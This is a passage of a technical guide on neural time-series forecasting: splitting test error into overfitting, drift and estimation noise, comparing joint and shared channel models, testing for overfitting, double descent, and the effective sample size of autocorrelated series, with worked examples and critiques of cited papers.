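Even a well-made refit can exaggerate what retraining would achieve, because it trains on blocks from both before and after the one it forecasts, and if the test period covers only winter, it can specialize in winter. A deployed forecaster can do neither. The difference c − d is therefore closer to an upper limit on what updating could recover. To estimate how much updating would recover in practice, the researcher can retrain the network at each origin of a rolling-origin evaluation and compare the result with c.

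Noise can make any part negative. Suppose c − d is 0.12, 0.01, 0.09, −0.02 and 0.15 on the five test blocks. The mean is 0.07 with a standard error of about 0.03, but this standard error is too small because the refits share most of their training data. Training each network from several random starting points shows how much of the variation comes from training itself. A clearly negative c − d usually means the refit had too little data, and a clearly negative d − b means the test period was easier. If b − a is clearly negative, the held-out blocks may be unusually calm, or some of their values may have leaked into training.

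If the researcher changes the forecaster because of the refit results, the same test period can no longer serve as untouched data for the final score.

### Two linear maps on nine datasets

Han and colleagues ran a closely related split in 2023 on the nine standard benchmarks. They used linear models, for which the algebra is exact, and compared a joint, channel-dependent map with a shared, channel-independent one. For an ETT dataset, which has seven channels, and a look-back window and horizon of 96 steps each, the joint map has 672 × 672 = 451,584 weights and the shared map has 96 × 96 = 9,216.

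For each map and dataset they computed four quantities:

- the train error, which is the error of the training-optimal weights on the training data;
- the best achievable test error, which comes from fitting the weights to the test data and scoring them on those same data;
- the actual test error of the training-optimal weights;
- the distance between the two sets of weights, measured by how far apart their forecasts are on the test windows.

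The last three have an exact relation. Let A hold the test inputs, with one row per window, and let B hold the outcomes. Let $W_{tr}$ be the weights that are optimal for the training data and $W_{te}$ those that are optimal for the test data. Since $W_{te}$ minimizes the squared error on the test data, the derivative of that error is zero there:

$$A^\top(AW_{te}-B)=0.$$

The refit's errors are thus orthogonal to every column of A, and so to any combination of those columns. The errors of the old weights are the refit's errors plus such a combination:

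$$AW_{tr}-B=(AW_{te}-B)+A(W_{tr}-W_{te}).$$

When both sides are squared and summed, the cross term vanishes, as in Pythagoras' theorem, leaving

$$\|AW_{tr}-B\|^2=\|AW_{te}-B\|^2+\|A(W_{tr}-W_{te})\|^2.$$

The actual test error equals the refit error plus the distance.

Suppose a model has one weight, the test inputs are 1 and 2, and the outcomes are 2 and 1.5. The best weight for the test data is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1.5)/(1² + 2²) = 1. The errors are then 1 and −0.5, and their squares sum to 1.25. If the training data give a weight of 1.4 instead, the errors are 0.6 and −1.3, and their squares sum to 2.05. The distance is 0.4² × 5 = 0.80, which equals the increase from 1.25 to 2.05.

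Han and colleagues write this relation as an inequality, with the two errors on the right-hand side in the wrong order, and treat the distance as an approximation. The relation is exact for least squares without a penalty. It does not hold for neural networks or for weights fitted with a penalty, so researchers have to measure c − d directly in those cases.

The joint map's refit error, like its train error, was lower than the shared map's on all nine datasets. This had to be so because a joint map can copy the shared map by giving zero weight to the other channels. However, the joint map's distance was usually more than ten times the shared map's. On the four ETT datasets, the refit errors were close but the distances were far apart, so the shared map forecast better. Han and colleagues describe the joint strategy as having high capacity and low robustness, and the shared strategy as the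 reverse. One summary bullet in their introduction swaps the two labels, but their analysis in section 4 uses them correctly.

They name Weather as the only dataset where the joint map's better fit outweighed its larger distance. The joint map's test MSE there at 96 steps was 0.165, against 0.202 for the shared map. In their benchmark, the joint linear map also did better on ILI, with 2.343 against 2.847 at 24 weeks, although their discussion of the split counts ILI among the shared map's wins.

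Sharing also helped nonlinear models. Han and colleagues trained seven kinds of forecaster, including boosted trees, recurrent networks and Transformers, both ways. Sharing lowered the MSE by an average of 26% to 40%, depending on the kind of forecaster.

### Drift or estimation noise

Han and colleagues attribute the joint map's large distance to drift between the training and test periods. But the distance is positive even without any drift, because both sets of weights contain estimation noise. Suppose the process stays the same, with k weights per forecast value, m independent training examples and n independent test examples. The training-optimal weights have an expected test error of about σ²(1 + k/m), and the refit has an expected error of σ²(1 − k/n) on its own data. By the relation above, the expected distance is the difference between them:

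$$\sigma^2k\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

A joint map over C channels has C times as many weights per forecast value as the shared map. It also has only 1/C as many examples, because the shared map gets a separate example from every channel. Its distance due to noise alone is therefore up to C² times larger, or 49 times for the seven-channel ETT datasets. *CATS-Linear* (2025) derives the same ratio for the variance of the two designs. Correlation between channels reduces the ratio, because seven similar channels don't provide seven independent examples. Even so, a distance ten times larger is not by itself evidence of drift.

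Scoring the refit on the same data it was fitted to understates its error, especially for the joint map. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the joint map has 672 weights per forecast value and 2,785 test windows. If the windows were independent, its refit error would be about 24% below the noise variance, compared with only 0.5% for the shared map. The windows overlap heavily, so the real bias is probably larger. On Electricity, the joint map has 30,816 weights per forecast value and only about 5,000 test windows, so it can fit the test period perfectly. Han and colleagues report errors of zero for joint maps on datasets with many channels. Taken at face value, a refit error of zero would mean the test period was perfectly predictable and the whole test error came from outdated weights.

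Their other evidence for drift is the smaller change in the average autocorrelation, on which the shared map depends. On ETTh2, that average changed by 0.37 between the training and test data, about one-twentieth of the change in the worst channel. Arithmetic guarantees part of this difference, because the measure is a sum of squared changes, and the squared change in an average can never exceed the average of the squared changes. The average would also appear to change less if the channels had not changed and their estimated autocorrelations were merely noisy. On seven of the nine datasets, the average changed less than most channels did. This is better evidence that sharing has an advantage, but it doesn't show the cause.

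Han and colleagues tested a remedy that gives a better indication. They subtracted each channel's last observed value from the input, added it back to the forecast, and penalized large weights. On ETTh2 at 48 steps, this changed the joint linear map's MSE as follows.

| Joint linear map on ETTh2, 48 steps | Test MSE |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.711 |
| Last value subtracted, negligible penalty | 0.335 |
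| Last value subtracted, best of seven penalties | 0.239 |
| Shared map, for comparison | 0.226 |

Subtracting the last value helps when a series settles at a new level. It should do little about estimation noise, because it leaves the number of weights unchanged. Most of the joint map's excess error on ETTh2 therefore probably came from drift in level. The penalty mainly reduces noise in the weights, and its smaller gain suggests that noise mattered too. The best penalty was chosen by test error, so the 0.239 is slightly optimistic.

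Han and colleagues did not report b, the error on held-out blocks inside the training period. It would have separated the two explanations more directly, because estimation noise raises b but drift after the training period does not change it.

### Later work on joint and shared models

Most of the small forecasters that Ait Yahia and colleagues surveyed in 2026 apply one shared function to each channel separately. Whether this is a good default depends on how much the channels help predict each other. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) trained four neural forecasters in both this shared form and a joint form that uses all channels together, tuning the look-back window for each. The shared form won 21 of 28 comparisons on seven standard datasets, although three of the 28 were decided by the other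 form running out of memory. On six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, the joint form won 18 of 24.

They explain the reversal with Granger causality tests, which measure whether adding one channel's past improves a linear forecast of another channel based on its own past. With 96 past steps, the average test statistic was 88.5 for the simulated systems and 1.4 for the standard datasets. On the standard datasets, then, the joint models' extra weights added estimation noise, while the other channels provided little extra information. They also suggest that stronger links between channels explain why PatchTST did less well on Weather, the dataset where Han and colleagues found that the joint linear map did better.

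In the simulated systems, equations fix the links between channels, so what a joint model learns about them still holds in the test period. Links between real channels may change, and more recent results on measured data still favour sharing. *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) reports an ablation of a forecaster that feeds its predictions back in as input. The shared version beat the joint version in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and horizon, and both losses were at 720 steps on air-quality data. On a solar-power dataset with 137 channels, the joint version's error roughly tripled beyond 96 steps.

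A trained network can also rely on other channels that are not the most useful ones. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, replaced the histories of all the other channels with histories from different times. The error of iTransformer, a joint Transformer, rose by 16% on average, so it was clearly using them. But the ranking of channels by how much the network depended on them had almost no relation to how much each channel helped a simple linear predictor. The rankings of three different networks also disagreed, with median correlations between −0.09 and 0.10. If equally capable networks depend on different channels, some of what they have learned may be specific to their training, and inferring a stable relationship from any one of them would be risky.

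Some designs lie between the two strategies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls this channel partiality, where each channel keeps some independence but interacts with related ones. *CATS-Linear* assigns each input to one of K shared models. This approach has K times the variance of a single shared model but less bias when the channels behave differently. Choi and colleagues froze a shared forecaster and added a correction of limited size based on other channels. This lowered the error in 12 of 16 dataset-horizon combinations, and the limit kept the forecast close to the shared forecaster's when the correction was wrong.

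For a given series, a researcher can compute the four errors for both a joint and a shared version of the same network. If the joint version has a much higher b, it has too many weights for the data, and a penalty or a partly shared design may help. If its b and d are lower but its c is higher, the other channels contain useful information whose relation to the target changed after training. Frequent retraining may then let the joint version outperform the shared one.

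## Testing for overfitting

The first part of the gap, b − a, is a network's error on held-out blocks minus its error on its training data. It combines the increase in error that any fitted model shows on new data with an avoidable increase from fitting noise. Most tests that separate the two need only a few extra training runs.

### How a network fits noise and one-off events

Suppose a faulty sensor records one value eight standard deviations too high in a year of hourly training data, with L = H = 96. Because the windows overlap, that hour is a target in 96 training examples, and its squared error is about 64 in each. If the average squared error elsewhere is 0.4, this hour produces about 2% of the training loss. Gradient descent can reduce that error by training the network to forecast a spike after some unusual feature of the 96 input windows before the fault, such as an oddly shaped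 afternoon. The network then forecasts a false spike the next time an afternoon has that shape.

Ordinary noise works in the same way on a smaller scale. Each noisy target shifts the weights in a slightly random direction. Most of these shifts cancel in a small model, but a large model has enough parameters to fit many of the noisy targets at once.

Four signs suggest that this has happened, but each has another possible cause. In the table, a seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training batches.

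| Sign of overfitting | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Held-out error rises during training while fitted error falls | The held-out data are from a later period that behaves differently |
| Held-out error varies widely between seeds | Training is unstable |
| The gap grows with the size of the model | Larger models rely on more relationships that later change |
| A linear model has the lower error on held-out data but the higher error on training data | The network relies on relationships that later change |

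Measuring held-out error on blocks inside the training period rules out most explanations that involve changes in the data over time. If a linear model has lower error than the network on both these blocks and the training data, the network has not learned even the simple part of the pattern, and the problem lies in how it trains.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots error against the number of epochs. The researcher saves the weights after each epoch and uses the same evaluation code to compute the error on the training windows, the held-out blocks and the later validation set. If the training error falls while the held-out error rises, the network is fitting noise. If only the validation error rises, a change in the process generating the data is a more likely cause than overfitting. If all three errors are still falling at the end, training stopped too early.

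*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that iTransformer's test error began to rise after the third epoch of training to forecast 336 steps of ETTh1. The paper attributes this to the usual loss, which counts every time step equally even though some are unpredictable. Its remedy, selective learning, leaves two kinds of time step out of the loss.

One mask removes uncertain steps. Each step is a target up to H times per epoch, each time with a different input window, so the method can compute the variance of the network's errors for that step. (Formally, it ranks steps by the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the errors, which gives the same order.) It drops the steps with the highest variance in the whole training set and updates this selection once per epoch. The mask would not remove the faulty hour, because the error there is about 8 from every window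 and so has low variance.

The other mask is for anomalies like that one. A large error alone doesn't identify them, since early in training it may only mean that the network has not yet learned a real pattern. The method therefore first trains a simple model on the same data, usually DLinear, a linear forecaster that handles trend and remainder separately. For each step it then computes

$$S = |\text{network's error}| - |\text{simple model's error}|$$

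and drops the steps with the smallest S in each window. Where the network's error is 1.0 and the simple model's is 0.2, S is 0.8, and the step stays because there is something left to learn. At the faulty hour both errors are about 8, so S is near zero. If the network starts to memorize the fault and its error falls to 5, S falls to −3 and the step becomes even more likely to drop out.

The published formula joins the two masks with a logical OR, so it would drop a step only if both masks rejected it. This can't be intended, because the recommended setting for Exchange uses only the anomaly mask, and the formula would then drop nothing.

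With both masks, iTransformer's test MSE on ETTh1 at 336 steps fell 8.1%, from 0.469 to 0.431, and the curve no longer rose. The average reduction over eight datasets was 6.5% for iTransformer and 37.4% for the older Informer. Masking the same share of steps at random did not help, so the choice of steps matters. Networks trained on one ETT dataset and tested on another also improved. For iTransformer trained on ETTh2 and tested on ETTh1, the MSE fell from 0.622 to 0.501.

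The tuning of the masking ratios is a weak point. The ratios differ greatly between datasets, from 10% for each mask on Electricity to a 90% anomaly mask on Exchange. The paper advises adjusting them until performance peaks, but its account of the tuning does not specify whether that means validation or test error. If it was test error, the reported gains are too large, because a ratio of zero gives the ordinary loss, so the best ratio found could hardly do worse than the original. In all 192 comparisons across models, datasets and horizons, the masked version's MSE was no higher than the original's. Selecting among a few ratios probably can't explain a 37% reduction, but it could explain a good part of the smaller ones. Choosing the ratios on validation data would avoid this problem.

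On a synthetic series without noise, dropping the most uncertain 10% of steps raised iTransformer's MSE from 0.030 to 0.157, while the anomaly mask changed almost nothing. Some steps with highly variable errors are hard but learnable, and masking them can make forecasts worse. If a network gets worse under the uncertainty mask, noise was probably not the problem.

### A capacity sweep

In a capacity sweep, the researcher trains the same kind of network at several sizes, for example with 16, 64 and 256 units per layer, and records the training error and held-out error for each. Both errors fall at first. Once held-out error rises while training error keeps falling, the extra weights are fitting noise. Each size needs its own learning rate and number of epochs, since settings that suit a small network can leave a large one poorly trained. Held-out error does not always keep rising with size,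 and finance researchers dispute whether very large models eventually forecast better.

Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, compared 9,120 network configurations on simulated daily financial returns. The expected return each day was a linear function of the previous day's return and shock, and volatility rose and fell in clusters. Fitting and validation used 1,024 days, and the test used 256. The networks were of three recurrent types, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One was a simple recurrent network, and the other two, the LSTM and the GRU, have more elaborate memory. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and the last column is the p-value of a residual test explained later.

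| Network | Layers × units | Fitted error | Test error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 × 50 | 0.230 | 0.253 | 0.18 |
| Simple | 4 × 50 | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 1 × 75 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 4 × 50 | 0.207 | 0.393 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 1 × 50 | 0.309 | 0.310 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 4 × 50 | 0.206 | 0.393 | 0.00 |

The four-layer LSTM has the second-lowest fitted error in the table and ties for the worst test error. This looks like overfitting, but the networks differ in more than depth. Berger picked the four-layer networks for their low fitted error and trained them with smaller batches than the one-layer networks. The four-layer LSTM and GRU also trained for more epochs. The paper's text gives a test error of 0.317 for four-layer LSTMs, perhaps the lowest that any of them reached, and that figure may better reflect the effect of depth alone. Berger chose the one-layer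 networks partly by their test errors, so those errors are slightly optimistic.

### Several seeds

Training the same network from several seeds shows how much of its held-out error is due to chance in training. For squared error the split is exact:

$$\text{average MSE of the networks} = \text{MSE of their averaged forecast} + \text{average squared distance from that forecast}.$$

If five networks trained with different seeds have an average MSE of 0.45 and their averaged forecast has an MSE of 0.40, disagreement between the seeds accounts for 0.05 of the average MSE. Averaging the forecasts removes this part of the error.

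The spread across seeds depends on the dataset, horizon and model. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports five-seed standard deviations in test MSE of 0.013 on ETTh1 and 0.012 on ETTh2 at 720 steps, but at most 0.001 on Weather at any horizon. In *SAMformer* (2024), Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues trained TSMixer, a network of fully connected layers, five times on Traffic. At 336 steps, its MSE had a mean of 0.747 and a standard deviation of 0.277, so a single run could have given a very misleading estimate of its error.

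Many papers base their main results on one fixed seed. *AROpt* (2026) uses one seed to match earlier work, but adds a five-seed check on Weather, where most standard deviations are below 0.005. *OrangeTree* (2026) also adds a five-seed check. On ETTh1, its average MSE over the seeds was 0.432, against 0.438 for the best competitor, but the standard deviation was 0.008, larger than the margin. By contrast, *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), with 918 experiments, found that variation over three seeds was negligible compared with the differences between models.

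A small spread among the networks' forecasts does not rule out overfitting. The networks are all trained on the same data, so they may all learn to forecast a spike after the same unusual afternoon. To catch this, the researcher can also leave out a different block of the training data in each run and measure how much the forecasts change.

### Breaking the link between inputs and targets

Another test measures how much a network can memorize when there is nothing to learn. The researcher cuts the training period into blocks of a week or two and pairs the input windows from each block with the targets from another block chosen at random. The order inside each block stays the same, so neighbouring examples still overlap as they do in the real data. The researcher then trains the network with its usual settings and computes its training error.

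Once the link between inputs and targets is broken, the best forecast on standardized data is close to the mean, with an MSE of about 1. If the network reaches a training MSE of 0.40, it has memorized 60% of the variance, and a low training error on the real data is weak evidence that it has learned a real relationship. If it reaches only 0.95, most of its training skill on the real data reflects a real relationship. The test tends to overstate memorization, because networks learn real patterns first when there are any. If the network beats the mean on held-out data with the link broken in the same way, information is leaking somewhere.

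In a series with a daily cycle, shifting all the targets by a fixed number of hours does not break their link to the inputs, because the network can learn the new phase. Each block of targets must therefore start at a random hour. A network with instance normalization also adds the input window's level back to its forecast. That level is wrong for the shifted targets, so the comparison should use normalized targets.

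White noise gives a similar test, because past values don't help to predict the next one. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, trained 15 neural forecasters on white noise and had them forecast ten steps of unseen data. Predicting the mean gave an MSE of 0.986. Ten of the networks came within 2.3% of that, but PatchTST was 10% worse, and N-HiTS, which combines forecasts made at several time scales, was 72% worse, at 1.694. When the targets are independent of the inputs, the excess error over predicting the mean equals the average squared distance of the forecasts from the true mean. The N-HiTS forecasts therefore varied around the mean with a standard deviation of about 0.84, almost as much as the series itself.

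### Series with a known best forecast

Researchers can test for overfitting on a simulated series because its irreducible error is known. They generate a series with about the same length, cycles and noise level as the real one, train the network on it with the usual settings, and compare the network's fitted and held-out errors with the error of the best possible forecast. A fitted error below the noise variance is direct evidence that the network has fitted noise, because no forecast made without seeing the outcomes could have so low an error on average.

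Tan and colleagues also tested series generated by simple rules, again forecasting ten steps ahead. The reference forecast is the mean for white noise and the last value for a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise. For the ARMA series, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock, the reference forecast comes from a fitted ARIMA model, a statistical model of the same kind.

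| Series | Reference | DLinear | PatchTST | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.69 |
| ARMA | 6.09 | 6.47 | 7.60 | 9.96 |
| Random walk | 5.38 | 11.24 | 6.60 | 21.82 |

Predicting the mean of the ARMA series gives an MSE of 8.71. DLinear achieved about 86% of the possible improvement over that, PatchTST achieved 43%, and N-HiTS did worse than the mean. On the random walk, however, DLinear's error was more than twice the reference. Test errors alone can't show whether a network has fitted noise or failed to learn the rule, so a researcher repeating the experiment should also record training errors.

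Simulation can also reveal differences that noise hides. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues took a clean periodic signal and added noise with ten times its variance. Fourteen of the 15 networks had test MSEs between 1.03 and 1.09 against the noisy values. Against the clean signal, whose variance is about 0.1, their errors ranged from 0.025 for TimesNet, a convolutional network, to 0.082 for PatchTST. TimesNet had recovered roughly three-quarters of the signal and PatchTST less than a fifth.

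A fitted ARIMA model is an imperfect reference because it has estimation error of its own. *The Simulacrum* (2026) points out that the best forecaster for data from an unknown ARIMA process would average over all the plausible orders and parameters, and that a fitted model only approximates it. A reference that uses the true parameters is stricter, but it must use only data from before the forecast origin, as in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026). The simulated series must also resemble the real one in the features that matter for forecasting. In experiments with *SynForecast* (2026), an open library with 32 generators, networks trained on simulated data without daily cycles forecast real hourly series badly, and adding the cycles cut their error by 43% to 63%.

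### Checking the residuals

Residuals are the differences between the true values and the forecasts. If a one-step forecaster has learned everything that past values can tell it, its residuals are uncorrelated over time. The Ljung-Box test checks this with

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_j^{\,2}}{T-j},$$

where T is the number of residuals and $\hat\rho_j$ is their autocorrelation at a delay of j steps. When there is no correlation, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With 1,000 residuals and an autocorrelation of 0.1 at a delay of one step, Q for m = 1 is about 10 and the p-value is about 0.002.

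The p-values in Berger's table come from this test. Every LSTM and GRU in it left correlated residuals, including the four-layer networks with the lowest fitted errors. Those networks had reproduced a lot of noise and still missed part of a simple linear rule, so a low fitted error did not mean that they had learned the predictable part. The simple networks passed, but they failed in further simulations where the previous shock had a weight of 0.5 or more, and they also failed without dropout. Berger suspects that the networks without dropout overfitted, but overfitting usually lowers the fitted error, and theirs was slightly higher than with dropout.

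A network can pass the test and still be overfitted, since one that has memorized its training data leaves tiny residuals that may show no correlation at all. It is better to run the test on held-out residuals too. Volatility clustering, which is present in Berger's series, makes the standard test reject too often. Even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors when they are made several steps ahead. In the earlier autoregressive example with φ = 0.9, successive two-step errors share a shock and have a correlation of 0.50. The test should therefore use one-step errors, or only delays of at least H steps.

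### A small transformer that missed a linear rule

Ilbert and colleagues used synthetic data to study why transformers often forecast worse than linear models. They generated random input windows of 512 steps and seven channels, then applied a fixed linear map and added noise to produce the next 96 steps. They used 10,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for validation. Because the windows were independent and the map was the same throughout, neither overlap between windows nor distribution shift could affect the result.

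The transformer had a single attention layer, which mixed the channels using weights computed from the data. The network added the mixed channels to the original input and passed the sum through a linear output layer. It could represent the true rule exactly by setting the attention's contribution to zero and copying the rule into the output layer. The data were also ample, since each forecast step needs 512 output weights and seven channels in 10,000 windows give 70,000 examples. With that many examples, ordinary least squares should come within about 1% of the noise level.

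The trained transformer nevertheless had a much higher validation error than least squares. Freezing the attention layer at its random starting values and training only the output layer lowered the error, though not to the optimum. Other optimizers and learning rates gave the same pattern. When the attention layer was trained, its weights moved close to the identity matrix within the first epoch, so that each channel attended almost only to itself, and they barely changed afterwards.

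Ilbert and colleagues then measured sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. At a sharp minimum a tiny change in the weights raises the loss a lot, so a fit that is good on the training sample may be poor on a new one. The transformer's minimum was about 10,000 times sharper than the one it reached with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). This training method minimizes the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

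$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Each SAM step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. With SAM, the same transformer reached the least-squares solution. Rescaling the weight matrices instead spread the attention more evenly but did not fix the forecasts, which suggests that concentrated attention was not the cause.

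The original failure is labelled overfitting in the paper's captions but attributed in its text to trainability, the difficulty of finding good weights by gradient descent. According to the text, training the attention layer instead of freezing it adds only 2% more trainable parameters, too few to explain the difference. That figure is doubtful, because the paper's formulas imply at least 4%, and much more for a wide attention layer. SAM's success is better evidence for trainability, since it recovered the rule without removing any weights. The failure is still overfitting in the sense used here, whatever the size of the network, so a smaller network is not always the cure for overfitting.

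For real data, SAMformer combines the SAM-trained transformer with instance normalization. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, its test MSE over five seeds was 0.381 with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with an MSE of 0.509 and a standard deviation of 0.031 for the same kind of transformer without SAM. SAM also lowered TSMixer's error by 9.6% on average, so the benefit is not specific to attention. However, SAMformer performs only about as well as simple models. The plain linear map of Ait Yahia and colleagues, with a longer look-back window, had an MSE of 0.373 on the same task. On Exchange at 96 steps, SAMformer's MSE was 0.161, about twice that of repeating the last value.

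### Training past the rise

A rise in validation error may also be temporary. In epoch-wise double descent, the error falls, rises as the network overfits, and then falls again with much longer training. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in three transformers, Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, on the nine standard datasets. The original papers trained for at most ten epochs, with an early-stopping patience of three. Assandri and colleagues raised both limits to 1,000, but used a shorter patience for FEDformer on three datasets. For Autoformer on Exchange, the validation error climbed from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. Early stopping with the original patience would have ended that run long before the second fall.

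Longer training improved FEDformer in 62.5% of comparisons, by 6% on average, and made it about 3% worse in the others. On ILI, its test MSE fell by 10% to 19%, depending on the horizon. Informer did not benefit overall. Its MSE fell in 17 of 36 combinations of dataset and horizon and rose in 19. In the Exchange example, Autoformer's test MSE improved at 96 and 720 steps but rose from 0.300 to 0.441 at 192 steps and from 0.509 to 1.080 at 336. A second descent in validation error does not guarantee one in test error, particularly when the validation months are unlike the test months.

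The experiment also changed the learning rate schedule. The original set-up shrinks the rate exponentially throughout training, so the weights soon almost stop changing. Assandri and colleagues held the rate constant after epoch 5. They also copied the baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new schedule or from differences between runs, rather than from double descent. The result is still useful because it means the published versions of some of these models were undertrained.

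Earlier theory gives some idea of when to expect a second descent. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain it by the different speeds at which parts of a network learn. Each part improves and then overfits at its own pace, so the total test error can fall, rise and fall again. In image classifiers, adjusting the step size for each layer removed the second descent and made early stopping work better. Early stopping takes much less computation than training for 1,000 epochs.

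Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found two noise thresholds in both a solvable linear model and an image classifier. Below the first, test error does not fall a second time during training. Between the two, it falls again to a lower level than before, so early stopping gives a worse model. Above the second, the error may still fall again, but early stopping gives the best result. In the classifier the effect began when about 2.5% of the training labels were wrong. Forecasting targets are usually much noisier than that, so early stopping is probably the better default for most series, although label errors and forecasting noise are not directly comparable.

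Later work on forecasting has mostly tried to prevent the rise in test error. Selective learning, which came two years after the double-descent experiments, changes the loss so that test error on ETTh1 stays low without relying on a second descent.

A network's training error helps to choose between these explanations. If a linear model fits the training data about as well as the network does, the network has probably failed to train, and SAM, a different learning rate or a frozen layer is worth trying. If the network's training error is far below the linear model's but its error on the held-out blocks is higher, fewer weights, masking or earlier stopping should help more, though SAM may help too, as it did on the synthetic data. If the validation error has risen and the learning rate had already decayed to almost zero, one long run at a constant rate will show whether the error falls again.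 The later weights are worth keeping only if they also do better on a held-out block that was not used to choose the epoch.

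## How much independent data a long series contains

How much noise a network fits depends largely on how many weights it has for each independent observation. A time series usually contains far fewer independent observations than training windows.

### The expected gap in linear regression

For a correctly specified linear model with p weights, n independent examples and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. Both results follow from how least squares fits the weights. The fitted values are the vector of outcomes multiplied by a matrix H that depends only on the inputs. H projects onto the p-dimensional space that the inputs span, so its diagonal elements sum to p. The training errors are (I − H)ε, where ε is the noise vector, and their squares have an expected sum of σ²(n − p).

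Now suppose the process produces a new outcome at each of the same inputs, with new noise ε′. The errors are ε′ − Hε, because the fitted weights still depend on the old noise, and the expected sum of their squares is σ²(n + p). Dividing each sum by n gives the two formulas. With 97 weights (96 past values and an intercept) and 966 examples, the number of weeks in the ILI record, the expected mean squared error is 0.90σ² on the training outcomes and 1.10σ² on the new ones.

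Real forecasts also use new inputs, which raises the error slightly. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the expected error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), or 1.11σ² in this example. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) extends the usual measure of model complexity to new inputs for methods such as ridge regression and random forests.

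The formulas also give p/n from the two errors. If a is the fitted error and b is the error on held-out blocks from the same period, then p/n = (b − a)/(b + a). The invented network with a = 0.20 and b = 0.27 has a ratio of 0.15, so it overfits about as much as a linear model with 15 weights for every 100 independent examples.

For other methods, the effective degrees of freedom replace p. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use the statistician Bradley Efron's definition:

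$$\text{EDF}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t}\text{Cov}(y_t,\hat y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is an outcome and $\hat y_t$ its fitted value. This measures how closely the fitted values follow the particular outcomes in the sample, and the expected gap on fresh outcomes is 2σ²EDF/n. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, shows why a raw count of weights can mislead. With 1,000 predictors and an enormous penalty, only the intercept is free to follow the data, and the effective degrees of freedom are about 1. With 15 predictors and no penalty, they are 16. For a neural network, a researcher can estimate them by adding a little random noise to the training targets, retraining from the same seed, and measuring how far the fitted values move with the noise.

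### What dependence does to the sample size

These formulas assume independent noise, but neighbouring values in a series resemble each other. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ = 0.9, values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. If each value has variance s², the mean of n values has a variance of approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}0.9^k\right)=\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9}=\frac{19s^2}{n}.$$

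The effective sample size for the mean is therefore n(1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), which makes 966 weeks equivalent to about 51 independent observations. The training mean used to scale the data then has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, so a forecaster may start with a noticeably wrong level.

Regression weights need a different formula because their errors come from products of an input and a noise term. In a one-step forecast, the noise is new at every step. The products are then uncorrelated over time, however persistent the inputs are, and all 966 weeks count. At longer horizons, the errors of neighbouring examples share most of their noise. If both the inputs and the errors follow first-order autoregressions, with coefficients φ and ψ, the effective sample size for a single weight is approximately

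$$n\,\frac{1-\varphi\psi}{1+\varphi\psi}.$$

For a weight that links the latest value directly to the value 24 steps later, a similar calculation gives about 105 effective observations in the 966-week example. The same record therefore contains 51, 105 or 966 effective observations, depending on what the forecaster estimates from it.

Measuring more often does not add much independent data either. ETTm1 has four times as many training steps as ETTh1, but both training sets cover the same 360 days. Nagel (2025) explains in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that when predictors change slowly, the time span of the record determines how much a model can learn, because readings taken close together are nearly the same.

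No formula gives the effective sample size for a deep network, but counting the non-overlapping targets is a useful rough check. The counts below are for ETTh1 with a look-back window of 96 hours.

| Horizon | Training windows | Separate targets in 8,640 training hours | Test windows | Separate targets in 2,880 test hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 8,449 | 90 | 2,785 | 30 |
| 336 | 8,209 | 25 | 2,545 | 8 |
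| 720 | 7,825 | 12 | 2,161 | 4 |

Overlapping windows add some information beyond these counts, because each pairs a slightly different input with a slightly different target. But adjacent targets may be correlated even when they don't overlap. The right count also depends on the pattern being learned. The training data contain 360 daily cycles and 51 complete weeks, but only one winter. A network can learn a typical daily pattern from these data, but it can't distinguish the usual features of winter from those specific to that year.

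### Retraining on growing amounts of history

A learning curve over data size shows more directly whether too little data is hurting the forecasts. The researcher retrains the same network on, for example, the latest 3, 6 and 12 months of history and measures error on the same later held-out data each time. Each run should have a similar number of weight updates, because an epoch over three months contains only a quarter as many as an epoch over twelve. Each size also needs several seeds, since small training sets tend to give more variable results.

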